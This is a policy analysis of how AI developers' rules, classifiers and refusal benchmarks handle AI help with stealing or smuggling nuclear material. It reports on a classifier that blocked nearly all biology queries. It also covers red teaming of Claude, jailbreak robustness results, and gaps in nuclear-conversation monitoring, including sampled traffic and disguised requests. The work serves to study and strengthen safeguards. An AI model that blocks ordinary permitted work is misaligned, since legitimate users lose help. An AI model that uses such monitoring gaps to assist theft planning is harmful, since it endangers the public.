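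Results from other fields do not consistently favour either side. In Gupta and colleagues' radiological scenario, the gains were in science and engineering. In the chemical scenario, the model improved the operational parts of existing plans but not the technical parts, and the improvement fell short of the standard for material uplift. Anthropic's reviewers were more impressed by planning and logistics than by technical detail. Whether a model helps more with operational or technical work may depend on the weapon, the model and how much the user already knows.

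Even a large gain on computer-based tasks may disappear in practice, as two recent biology studies listed by Gupta and colleagues illustrate. Arora and colleagues found that novices using AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biological tasks. Hong and colleagues, who tested 153 novices in a real laboratory, found no significant gain in their main measure of success, though AI modestly helped with some intermediate steps. Building a crude nuclear device also requires physical work, so AI's help with design could be less useful in practice than on such tasks. The same could be true of its help with planning a theft, because the thief would still have to get past the guards.

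The evidence therefore does not show that AI gives more uplift for acquisition than for design, and it gives no good reason to think the opposite. Because measured uplift does not yet support being stricter about acquisition help, developers who want to be stricter have to argue from how much room for improvement that step leaves and how much harm a mistake would do.

Newer models could quickly change these results, for either acquiring material or building a weapon. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. This took practical engineering, which Levi and Mueller thought was the hard part of making a bomb, although an electronic device is far easier to build and test than a nuclear one. A developer that tested only theft planning would not notice if its model became good at solving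 construction problems.

A better study would give the same model to similar groups, ask some to plan an acquisition and others to solve bomb-construction problems, and compare each with a group that had only a search engine. It would include people with some relevant experience and report how many times more likely the model made each group to succeed. The acquisition half could use an invented facility, so that a good plan would not endanger a real one. The construction half would be harder to run in public, because realistic problems and experts' reasons for marking an answer wrong could help somebody build a bomb.

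## What AI developers' written rules cover

Gupta and colleagues' smuggling study shows that developers can test whether their models help people acquire nuclear material, but whether a company runs such tests depends largely on its written rules. Developers write two main kinds of rules. A usage policy binds the people who use a model, and the company can suspend anyone who breaks it. A risk framework applies to the company itself. It lists the dangers the company will test its models for and usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company should add stronger safeguards.

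Asking a model to plan a plutonium theft would break almost any usage policy. But if the developer's risk framework leaves out nuclear theft, the company hasn't promised to test how well its model can plan one, or to build a filter that can detect disguised requests.

The table compares six documents in use in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds users. The other five are risk frameworks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). "No" means that a document does not name the activity, not that the company allows it.

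| Document | Acquiring nuclear material | Evading controls | Device design | Nuclear threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | Nuclear weapons and "precursors" | Yes, for weapons | Yes | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "Access to a nuclear threat" | Only "while remaining undetected" | "Development" | No |
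| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | No | No | "Development" | Yes, shared with other CBRN weapons |
| xAI, June 2026 framework | "Proliferation" | No | "Development" | No |

Of the six documents, only OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework clearly names the acquisition of nuclear material, and only Google's framework has a threshold that includes nuclear weapons.

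### Weapons and their precursors

Anthropic bans its users from designing, producing or acquiring nuclear weapons or their precursors. It also bans them from evading licensing or export controls to get weapons. Its examples of "weapons-critical technology" are fissile material production, enrichment and device design. None of these examples covers stealing, smuggling or buying existing material.

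The examples of enrichment and device design are recent. The April 2026 version archived in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) bans developing CBRN weapons or their precursors but mentions neither example. It also bans evading regulatory controls to acquire "weapons or their precursors". The current version's clause on evading controls mentions only weapons, but a separate clause bans acquiring precursors.

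Much therefore depends on what counts as a precursor. The word comes from chemistry, where it means a substance used to make another. Highly enriched uranium is a natural nuclear equivalent, so a smuggler who bought some would be acquiring a precursor to a weapon. A centrifuge part or a vacuum valve is less clearly one. Anthropic's policy doesn't define the word, but a buyer who evaded export controls would be breaking the law and therefore the policy anyway.

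No sensible reviewer would conclude from Anthropic's policy that plutonium smuggling is acceptable, but the policy's examples could still affect how well a model refuses. If the people who write requests for refusal training start from those examples, they will write many about enrichment and bomb design, and perhaps few about guards or couriers. Anthropic could fill this gap in the examples by adding the short phrase "theft or smuggling of fissile material".

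### What the general bans cover

Most acquisition help breaks several of Anthropic's other rules. Users may not break any applicable law, which rules out planning a theft, whatever the material is for. They may not support terrorism or help anyone acquire "illicitly acquired goods", a phrase that fits stolen uranium. The rules also ban extortion, such as blackmailing a guard; social engineering, such as posing as a supplier; and falsified documents, such as a forged import licence. Sabotage of a nuclear plant would come under the ban on disrupting critical infrastructure, though Anthropic's examples are systems such as power grids and water treatment.

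These bans work best when a request shows that the user intends to do something illegal. A model can refuse a weapons calculation whatever the user intends, but much of the acquisition help that worried the experts in the 2025 discussions looks innocent. That help also draws on public documents, so Anthropic's ban on misusing confidential data doesn't cover it. A rule that covered it would have to describe the worrying result, such as a reconstruction of a named site's security arrangements.

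A company may also guard against fraud much less strictly than against weapons of mass destruction. Its strongest safeguards usually cover the dangers in its risk framework. If the company classes a forged licence for nuclear equipment only as document fraud, it may give it the same attention as a forged payslip.

A broad rule would affect people with legitimate reasons to ask. Anthropic lets some verified users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, and it can agree on different restrictions with government customers. It does not mention a similar programme for people who work in nuclear security.

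### Anthropic's thresholds

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Anthropic would compare what these people could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. A model would reach the higher threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example with the design of new weapons.

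Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It still covers helping someone "obtain" a weapon, but only for chemical and biological weapons. Appendix B, which explains how Anthropic now uses its "AI Safety Levels", contains no nuclear terms. The abbreviation CBRN appears only in changelog entries about older versions. The changelog describes version 3.0, from February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite and gives no reason for leaving nuclear weapons out.

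The change may matter less than it seems, because the older policy was already mostly about biology in practice. Anthropic defined the higher threshold as enabling people with the skills of new PhD biologists to approximate a world-class bioweapons team. A model could have been excellent at designing nuclear weapons without meeting that definition. Anthropic also kept a list of the specific CBRN abilities that worried it, but it considered the list sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell from the 2025 policy whether the list included planning a nuclear theft.

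Nuclear work could still come under the threshold for automated research, which covers AI that does the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security. Anthropic gives weapons development and energy as examples of such fields, but for now it tests only for automated research on AI itself. It must also publish risk reports every three to six months. These must cover at least the dangers in the thresholds, but may also cover nuclear theft. Anthropic also runs a classifier for nuclear conversations, although no threshold in version 3.4 requires one.

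Anthropic still addresses nuclear weapons in another document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote in response to a California law. Since January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The framework covers nuclear and radiological threats and sorts models into capability tiers. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the same split between the two documents.

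Although Anthropic presents the Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of best practice, which may go beyond the law, the policy now covers less on nuclear weapons than the document the company wrote to comply with the law. When Anthropic announced that compliance framework, it praised the law for making sure that developers could not quietly abandon such commitments. The law seems to have kept Anthropic from quietly abandoning its own commitments on nuclear weapons.

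### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it moved nuclear and radiological abilities from its "tracked" categories to its "research" categories. OpenAI tests every major new model for the tracked dangers, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development. Research categories have no such thresholds, but OpenAI promises to study how the harm might happen and to develop tests for it. If a model turned out to have dangerous nuclear abilities, the company might strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

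OpenAI's definition of the nuclear danger includes helping someone gain "access to a nuclear threat" undetected, which could mean stealing a weapon or the material for one. But when OpenAI describes what its models refuse, it mentions only "high-risk queries related to building weapons". The company has therefore said it will study help with acquisition, but hasn't clearly said its models will refuse to give it.

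A tracked danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI doesn't say which of these conditions nuclear weapons fail. Its explanation suggests the main problem is measurement, because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, likewise describes tracked categories as areas where OpenAI already has mature tests.

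The secrecy argument is much stronger for design than for acquisition, since Gupta and colleagues have already published a test of smuggling plans. OpenAI already measures acquisition in biology, with tests that cover each stage of a biological threat from the first idea through acquisition to release, including whether a model can order the materials online. A nuclear version would be harder to write because plutonium isn't sold that way, but it wouldn't have to contain any weapons physics.

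OpenAI also cites physical barriers, including access to fissile material, as a reason for the move. Those barriers support a lower priority only if the model can't help anyone get past them. OpenAI puts nuclear research ahead of radiological research because it thinks nuclear attacks would be far more severe. That is probably true, but Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological scenario, so ordering the work by severity alone could leave the more likely misuse until last.

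OpenAI's framework may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising it after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, which placed Astra at Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Cyberattacks are prompting the revision, but it would be a convenient time to reconsider the nuclear category too.

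### The European wording

OpenAI (2026) published its second framework on 28 May to explain how it meets new legal requirements. These include California's law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach.

OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework covers smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A dirty bomb that closed several city blocks could plausibly cause $1 billion in losses but would be very unlikely to cause hundreds of billions.

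OpenAI defines CBRN risk as making attacks easier or worse through the "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials". This is the clearest mention of acquisition in any of the six documents, and it covers materials as well as finished weapons. It closely follows the Code's definition. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also used the Code to write a template that companies can adapt, with CBRN as one of four main risk categories. A company can therefore publish a document that mentions acquiring nuclear material without having thought much about nuclear theft.

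OpenAI builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and again cites classified knowledge and physical barriers when discussing nuclear ones. Its framework sorts models into three tiers. A model enters the second tier if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats. It enters the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as a biological one, or if it completes the work on a biological threat without human help. As written, a model could become very good at planning nuclear thefts and remain in the first tier, which is meant for models that give minimal or minor help.

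OpenAI says it will continue to develop threat models for nuclear and radiological risks and consult national security officials on how to assess them. This is reasonable for bomb design, where those officials hold most of the relevant knowledge. For theft, the company would also need to consult people who protect nuclear sites.

### Google's shared threshold

Google is the only one of the four developers whose main safety framework still has a capability threshold that includes nuclear weapons. A model reaches that threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 Google added a lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm, which may suit dirty bombs better.

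Google assesses uplift in "reference scenarios" that its framework does not describe. They could include stealing highly enriched uranium, or all be about pathogens. The framework refers to the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of a CBRN threat, and preparing a nuclear attack would surely include getting the material. But the framework sets one threshold for four very different kinds of weapon, which does not commit Google to testing each of them, let alone to testing for help with theft separately from help with design.

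The words "low to medium resourced actors" probably exclude most state programmes. Anthropic dropped its own threshold for helping state programmes after 2025, so neither company's main framework now has a published threshold for a model that helps a government's engineers build a nuclear weapon. This is a serious gap, because states are the main exception to the rule that nuclear material is too hard to get.

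Once a model reaches a threshold, Google decides how strong its safeguards must be based partly on what other public models can do and how often people have attempted that kind of misuse. Considering other models is sensible, but counting past attempts could be misleading for nuclear theft, because nearly all the recorded attempts predate capable models.

### xAI's critical steps

In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) listed five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon and restricted detailed help with each: planning, circumvention, materials, theory and methods. Circumvention meant getting around supply-chain controls to obtain restricted biological supplies or export-controlled chemical or biological equipment. Help with this step is therefore help with acquisition, and xAI used filters to look for it.

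xAI had no such list for nuclear weapons. It judged the risk acceptable because its models had probably not learned any secret nuclear information, and because "strict nuclear material security controls" would prevent anyone from acting on what the models did provide. Yet in the same document, xAI treated controls on biological supplies as something a model might help people evade.

This makes some sense, since a company that sells biological supplies relies heavily on paperwork, while a plutonium storage site also has armed guards. But xAI applied the same judgement to radiological materials, and strict security around plutonium does nothing to stop purchases like the ones GAO's investigators made.

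The numerical limits and tests in the 2025 framework also omitted nuclear weapons. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal test of biology and chemistry. The public tests the framework listed for dangerous knowledge covered biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. A model's answers to nuclear questions could have become much more useful without affecting any of these results.

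xAI's June 2026 framework is broader and vaguer than the earlier one. xAI no longer calls nuclear risk acceptable, and it promises heightened safeguards when a user shows an intent to develop, use or proliferate weapons of mass destruction. "Proliferation" normally means the spread of weapons to new owners, so it could include black-market sales and a state's purchases of centrifuge parts. A careful buyer would not reveal that intent, but xAI also filters conversations on CBRN topics, which could catch some requests that give no purpose. xAI still plans to identify the critical steps in each major danger and block help with them, but the framework no longer lists those steps, so a reader can't tell whether they now include evading nuclear export controls.

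## How well filters catch nuclear misuse

The best-documented filter for nuclear conversations is a classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA, part of the US Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and helps other states remove weapons-usable material. When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it reported a detection rate of nearly 95 per cent and no false alarms. Both figures come from a small test on invented conversations and don't show how well the classifier recognises help with theft or smuggling.

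### Building a filter around two kinds of secrecy

The NNSA could not hand over classified information, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic describes a process that avoided both:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude, which means they attacked it as a hostile user might, to see what it would reveal. The work began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet and later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed that no leading model had run in a top secret environment before.
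2. The NNSA used what it learned to write a list of risk indicators, signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

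Using synthetic prompts solved the secrecy problem but made the test easier. The classifier and the test prompts were both based on the NNSA's guidance, so any kind of misuse the guidance left out could be missing from both. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it measured the final results on new prompts or on ones it had already used to refine the classifier.

### What 94.8 per cent means

The classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones, and it labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly. Its only errors were therefore the 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts that it missed, which made up 3.8 per cent of all the prompts. This means that about 73 per cent of the test prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were harmful.

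An Anthropic spokesperson said in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* that the test used more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 219 were harmful and 81 benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. With so few harmful prompts, the true miss rate on similar ones could plausibly be from 3 to 9 per cent.

The classifier raised no false alarms in 81 benign conversations, which rules out false-alarm rates much above 4 per cent but not rates of 1 or 2 per cent. A classifier with a 1 per cent rate would have a 44 per cent chance of getting through all 81 without an error. At a 4 per cent rate, the chance would be about 1 in 27.

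Even these low rates would produce many false alarms, because harmful conversations are rare in real use. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means about 100 false alarms for each harmful conversation. The table covers other rates, and its last column gives the number of benign prompts a classifier would have to pass without error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its false-alarm rate is no higher than the one listed.

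| False-alarm rate | False alarms for each harmful conversation | Benign test prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 75 |
| 1% | 100 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 30,000 |

A hundred false alarms for each real case may be tolerable if a flag only sends the conversation to a reviewer. That rate would be much worse if every flag blocked a reply, because a hundred students, engineers and journalists would be refused an answer for each plotter stopped.

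The overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent is a poor guide to performance in real use, because nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If only one real conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a classifier that labelled every conversation benign would be 99.99 per cent accurate but catch no misuse. A larger test of false alarms would be fairly easy to build, since a model can write thousands of harmless questions about reactors and medical isotopes without anyone revealing a secret.

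### Real users and the news

Anthropic deployed the classifier experimentally on part of Claude's traffic. Based on the test, it had expected the classifier not to flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. When events in the Middle East later drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

Anthropic corrected these errors with hierarchical summarisation, a second stage of review that covers many flagged conversations together. One person's questions about enrichment can look suspicious, but if many people ask similar questions in the week of an air strike, it is easier to see that they are following the news.

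This second stage can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a harmful conversation that the classifier never flagged. A developer with such a stage could therefore lower the classifier's cut-off to catch more misuse, then use the summaries to remove the extra false alarms. That would work better for spotting dangerous users than for blocking dangerous answers, because a blocking filter has to act before the model replies.

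Anthropic's main evidence that the classifier catches misuse in practice is that it flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of the company's own red teamers, who were testing Claude and didn't know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than a test on prompts written for the classifier. But people paid to provoke a model probably ask more blatant questions than a careful smuggler would. Anthropic doesn't say how many conversations the classifier flagged in total or how many were real misuse.

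Partial coverage also lowers the chance of catching any one conversation, so a sampled filter is much better at finding persistent users than at stopping a single question. If Anthropic monitored a tenth of its traffic (an invented figure), a filter with a 94.8 per cent detection rate would have only about a 9 per cent chance of flagging a given harmful conversation. Someone who held 20 such conversations would have about an 86 per cent chance of being flagged at least once, provided that Anthropic sampled conversations independently and each one resembled the test prompts.

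### Would it recognise a theft plan?

The NNSA's indicators are secret, so outsiders can judge their scope only from descriptions. Anthropic says they concern "nuclear weapons development", and it calls the harmful test prompts "nuclear weapons queries". Its examples of harmless subjects are energy, medicine and policy. A question about moving plutonium past border detectors doesn't clearly belong with either the weapons queries or the harmless subjects.

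The indicators may still cover acquisition. The NNSA has long experience of securing and removing nuclear material, and Anthropic says the partnership began as an assessment of "nuclear proliferation risks", which could include procurement. A classifier may also flag requests its makers didn't anticipate if they are similar enough to known harmful ones. It would probably flag an open request for help stealing highly enriched uranium, but it might miss a request that never mentions anything nuclear.

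The published detection rate can't show how well the classifier catches prompts about theft or smuggling. If only 11 of the 219 harmful prompts had concerned either, the classifier could have missed all 11, caught everything else and still scored about 95 per cent. If none had, the score wouldn't measure how well it detects such prompts at all.

Anthropic and the NNSA could clear this up without publishing any indicators by reporting how many test prompts concerned theft, insider recruitment, smuggling, illicit purchase and weapon design, with a detection rate for each. A plotter would learn little from these rates as long as the prompts stayed secret, though if a rate were very low, it might be worth improving the filter before publishing it.

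Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued in WIRED in October 2025 that if Claude was never trained on sensitive nuclear data, its failure to produce dangerous answers doesn't show that the NNSA's questions were comprehensive. The model may have lacked the information to answer them. She thought that such an inconclusive result, combined with common nuclear knowledge, was a poor basis for a list of risk indicators. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, is about building protections ahead of future risks.

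Khlaaf is right that the red teaming alone can't show the list is complete. But NNSA specialists know from their own work what someone building a weapon would need to ask, and they can recognise such a question whether or not Claude can answer it. A bigger weakness may be that the NNSA had to share the list with Anthropic, so it may have had to leave out the most revealing signs.

Anthropic's reply is a good reason to build a filter early, before models can do much harm, but it doesn't resolve the question about completeness, which is also the main uncertainty about acquisition help. Khlaaf's point about training data applies less to theft than to bomb design. The experts in the 2025 discussions worried largely about models combining public documents, which requires no secret training data.

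### What refusal benchmarks ask

Outsiders can also test models with refusal benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests used to measure what a model will answer. Several include nuclear requests, but they are of little use for measuring whether a model would help someone acquire nuclear material.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed description of such a test. Experienced red teamers at Scale AI wrote 500 requests designed to get around models' refusals, each with a harmless counterpart on a similar subject. The requests cover weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), political violence, and crime. Of the 180 weapons requests, 47 are radiological or nuclear.

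Knight and colleagues give three examples of what belongs in the nuclear group: advice on acquiring nuclear material, help with weapon design, and the development of enhanced radiation weapons. The last two concern the weapon itself, but the examples don't show how many of the 47 requests are about material and how many are about weapons. The 500 requests are public, so a nuclear specialist could sort the 47 in an afternoon.

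Even an equal split would leave only about 23 requests on acquisition. If a model refused half of them, its true refusal rate on similar requests could be between about 30 and 70 per cent. Knight and colleagues also acknowledge that the red teamers lacked the specialised knowledge of real plotters. Every test consists of a single request, whereas a theft plan would more likely develop over a long conversation.

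Other parts of the benchmark come closer to some kinds of acquisition help. Eighty requests concern coordinating illicit activities and 67 concern fraud, categories that include smuggling and weapons trafficking in the first case and forged documents and impersonation in the second. One published example asks for a retelling of the 1950 Brink's robbery in Boston in which the thieves get past modern security. Its harmless counterpart asks only for an account of the real robbery. A model that answers the first request might also help plan a theft of plutonium, although bank-style robbery is a more familiar subject than theft from a nuclear store.

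Knight and colleagues scored each answer by asking three AI judges between four and seven yes-or-no questions about its harmful content. The risk score is the percentage of questions to which most judges answered yes. The results for five open-weight models allow a rough comparison between weapons and crime:

| Model | Weapons requests | Crime requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
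| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.4 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.3 | 22.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 61.8 | 59.0 |

No model's two scores differ by more than about three points. If developers had trained these models to be much stricter about weapons than about smuggling and fraud, the weapons scores should have been clearly lower. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of requests may not be equally hard to refuse. All five models are also old, and the scores measure the models' own refusals rather than the performance of a separate classifier like Anthropic's.

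Newer tests do not fill the gap. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) compares models' answers in English and Korean on 1,235 adversarial tasks. Its weapons subjects include "acquisition methods", alongside synthesis and weaponisation. That heading covers chemical, biological and explosive weapons as well as nuclear ones, so most of the requests under it could be about buying chemicals.

*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) used 50 nuclear prompts of its own, divided equally among knowledge retrieval, process instructions, novelty generation and synthesis guidance. These categories sort prompts by the kind of answer a user wants, not by the stage of a plot. A request for a smuggling plan and a request about machining metal could both count as process instructions. The study also reused the 180 weapons requests from *FORTRESS*, so its results are only partly independent of the earlier ones.

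*AIR-Bench 2024* is broader still. It covers 314 kinds of risk drawn from government regulations and company policies, with one heading for the use and development of weapons. Developers' policies mention weapons development far more clearly than nuclear theft, and a benchmark based on them may well share that gap. Knight and colleagues say it lacks depth on national security. Stanford AIMS's *AIR-Bench 2024* page now marks the test as saturated, meaning that scores are too close together to separate models well. A good score therefore gives little reassurance about nuclear smuggling.

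The published categories therefore do not show what share of nuclear test requests concerns acquisition. The wording in *FORTRESS* leans towards design, and the wording in the others is too general to tell. A developer's model could do well on all of these tests without anyone having checked how it responds to requests for help stealing plutonium.

More recent results suggest that such a check would be worthwhile. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in August, tested leading models on weapons and cyberattacks using widely available jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past refusals. Robustness varied substantially between developers and between the two subjects, and several leading models did not meet what the paper calls a minimal standard. The paper adds that developers have worked hardest on biological weapons and cyberattacks, so weaknesses there probably mean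 weaknesses elsewhere too. Nuclear theft has probably had much less attention.

### Who else uses the classifier?

A filter on one company's models does little if a plotter can use another company's. To estimate the effect, Knight and colleagues took the most harmful answer that any of the 26 models they tested gave to each request. Those answers had an average risk score of 89, compared with 14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strictest model.

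Anthropic seems to have had this problem in mind when it offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, so that any developer could build a similar classifier with the NNSA. More than a year later, no other developer has publicly said it has done so. Some may have their own nuclear filters, and companies have security reasons to say little about them. The method may also have spread privately through the forum's nuclear group.

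To copy the classifier, another company would need the NNSA's indicators, or its own list from similar specialists, and would have to test the result on its own users' conversations. Open-weight developers would benefit least, because their users can run the model without the filter.

Politics may also have made cooperation harder. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The defence secretary also called the company a "supply chain risk". A week later, Salem (2026) wrote in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the dispute could affect the joint work on the classifier.

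The order did not require Anthropic to switch off a filter on its own systems. But NNSA staff found the indicators by using Claude, and a ban on using it would make it hard for them to repeat that work on newer models. The indicators date from 2025, when Claude mostly answered questions. They might not cover the broader instructions that a model able to work alone for hours may receive, such as a request to research a site and report back.

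## Refusing acquisition help without blocking ordinary work

The main practical objection to stricter rules on acquisition help is that most of that help has no obvious connection to nuclear material. Thieves need to know about locks and shift patterns, and smugglers need to know about freight. Security managers, recruiters, shippers and buyers ask AI models about the same subjects every day. Questions about bomb physics are easier to filter because they contain unusual words.

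The experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum stressed repeatedly that the misuse they feared resembles misuse against critical infrastructure in general. None of the AI abilities that worried them is specific to nuclear sites, so a purely nuclear filter is hard to build, but one rule could cover a plutonium store, a dam and a water plant. A developer could write that rule without much nuclear expertise.

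A recent case in biology suggests how much harmless work a broad filter can interrupt. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail. In its tests, the new version cut these interruptions by about 85 per cent. Anthropic still blocked some requests that were very likely harmless, as a safety margin, along with professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

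Anthropic was able to start with a broad filter on biology because the subject is easy to recognise and blocking it left everyone else free to use the model. A filter that blocked site security, hiring, freight and purchasing would interrupt a large share of office work. Rules on acquisition help therefore have to start narrow and rely on signals within the request.

### Signals and measures

Four signals could help separate harmful requests from ordinary ones: a stated intent to do harm, a named site, a controlled material, and an attempt to hide something from the authorities. Stated intent is the clearest signal but also the easiest to leave out. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, argue that filters should track what a user has obtained separately from the purpose the user gives, because anyone can claim an innocent purpose.

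The other signals are weak on their own. People who live near a reactor name it in their questions, and hospital staff ask about caesium-137. Concealment is stronger evidence, since few honest shippers want to hide their cargo from customs. A combination of signals, such as a controlled material and concealment, is better evidence than any one signal.

| Kind of help | Lawful users with similar questions | Main signals of harm | Measures that fit |
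|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a theft | Guards, operators, regulators, journalists | A named site and interest in its weak points | Refusal, limits on combining site information, verified access |
| Recruiting an insider | Recruiters, security trainers, job applicants | A named employee, bribery or pressure | Refusal, review across conversations |
| Passing borders | Customs officers, freight companies, hospitals | Controlled material and concealment | Refusal, verified access |
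| Illicit purchase | Exporters, laboratories, manufacturers | A false end use, or an offer of HEU or plutonium | Refusal, review across conversations, referral to authorities |

Lackner and Kara propose the limits on site information. The other pairings are extrapolated from what developers already do in biology and cybersecurity, and no one has measured their effect on nuclear requests.

### Planning a theft

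A model can help a security manager design a training exercise at an imaginary plutonium store, but refuse to rank real stores by how easy they would be to rob, which a plotter might ask for. Almost no honest user would lose anything from that refusal.

Requests about public documents are harder to judge. A campaigner may want a summary of a nuclear plant's safety filings, while another user may want the model to combine those filings with satellite images and news reports to work out how guards protect the plant. One workable limit would let a model summarise any single public document but not combine several to work out a named site's defences.

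Developers don't know which conclusions a facility keeps secret, but redactions give them a partial guide. Lackner and Kara worry that models could fill in the blacked-out parts of published documents. A redaction shows where someone decided to withhold information, so developers could make a model refuse to guess the missing text even if they don't know what it says. The rule would need exceptions for historians working on old files, but it would be simple to state and test for documents about an operating nuclear site.

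Operators and regulators have good reason to ask for the analysis that the limit forbids, because they need to know how much their own publications reveal. Verified access could let them get it. Journalists who investigate poor security would probably not qualify and would lose some help, but they could still ask about past failures that official inquiries have described, such as the Y-12 break-in.

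### Recruiting an insider

A recruiter might ask for a harmless message inviting reactor technicians to apply for a job. Another user might ask for a message that offers a technician money for access to a nuclear material store, or threatens to expose her debts. An AI can easily refuse the second request because of the bribe or threat, even if the user never mentions plutonium.

Someone plotting to obtain nuclear material might hide that purpose and ask only for background on a site's staff. Anthropic already forbids users to compile personal information about people in order to harass, intimidate or harm them. A rule for nuclear sites could go a little further and stop a model from identifying the employees most open to pressure, whatever reason the user gives. This should rarely interfere with recruiting, because few recruiters need to know that about a candidate.

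Security trainers need realistic examples. Lackner and Kara recommend that sites prepare staff for recruitment attempts by AI-powered chatbots, and a trainer may well ask a model to write a sample attempt. The model could set the example at an invented site and point out the warning signs. A plotter could adapt the text, but would still have to find a willing employee.

A group that wants to get a member hired at a nuclear facility may ask an AI only for help with a cover letter. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who used AI to help with cover letters and interview answers while seeking remote jobs under false identities. Each request looked ordinary, and the AI's developer had to compare many users' conversations to detect the scheme.

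That comparison might work against an organised group that sends out dozens of similar applications, but it would probably miss a single false applicant for a guard job. Refusing to help with applications to nuclear employers would be absurd, since nearly all the applicants are honest and the sites need staff. The employer's own vetting is a much better check than anything a model can do.

### Passing borders

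A freight company might ask which documents a shipment of medical isotopes needs, while a smuggler might ask how to keep radioactive material from setting off a detector. These requests are easier to tell apart than most, because lawful shippers declare what they carry. A model can explain the paperwork in full and refuse any help with hiding the material.

The rule should cover the radioactive sources used in dirty bombs as well as highly enriched uranium and plutonium, because Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in their radiological scenario. This broader rule would do little to hinder honest users as long as it applies to concealment and still allows ordinary questions about transport.

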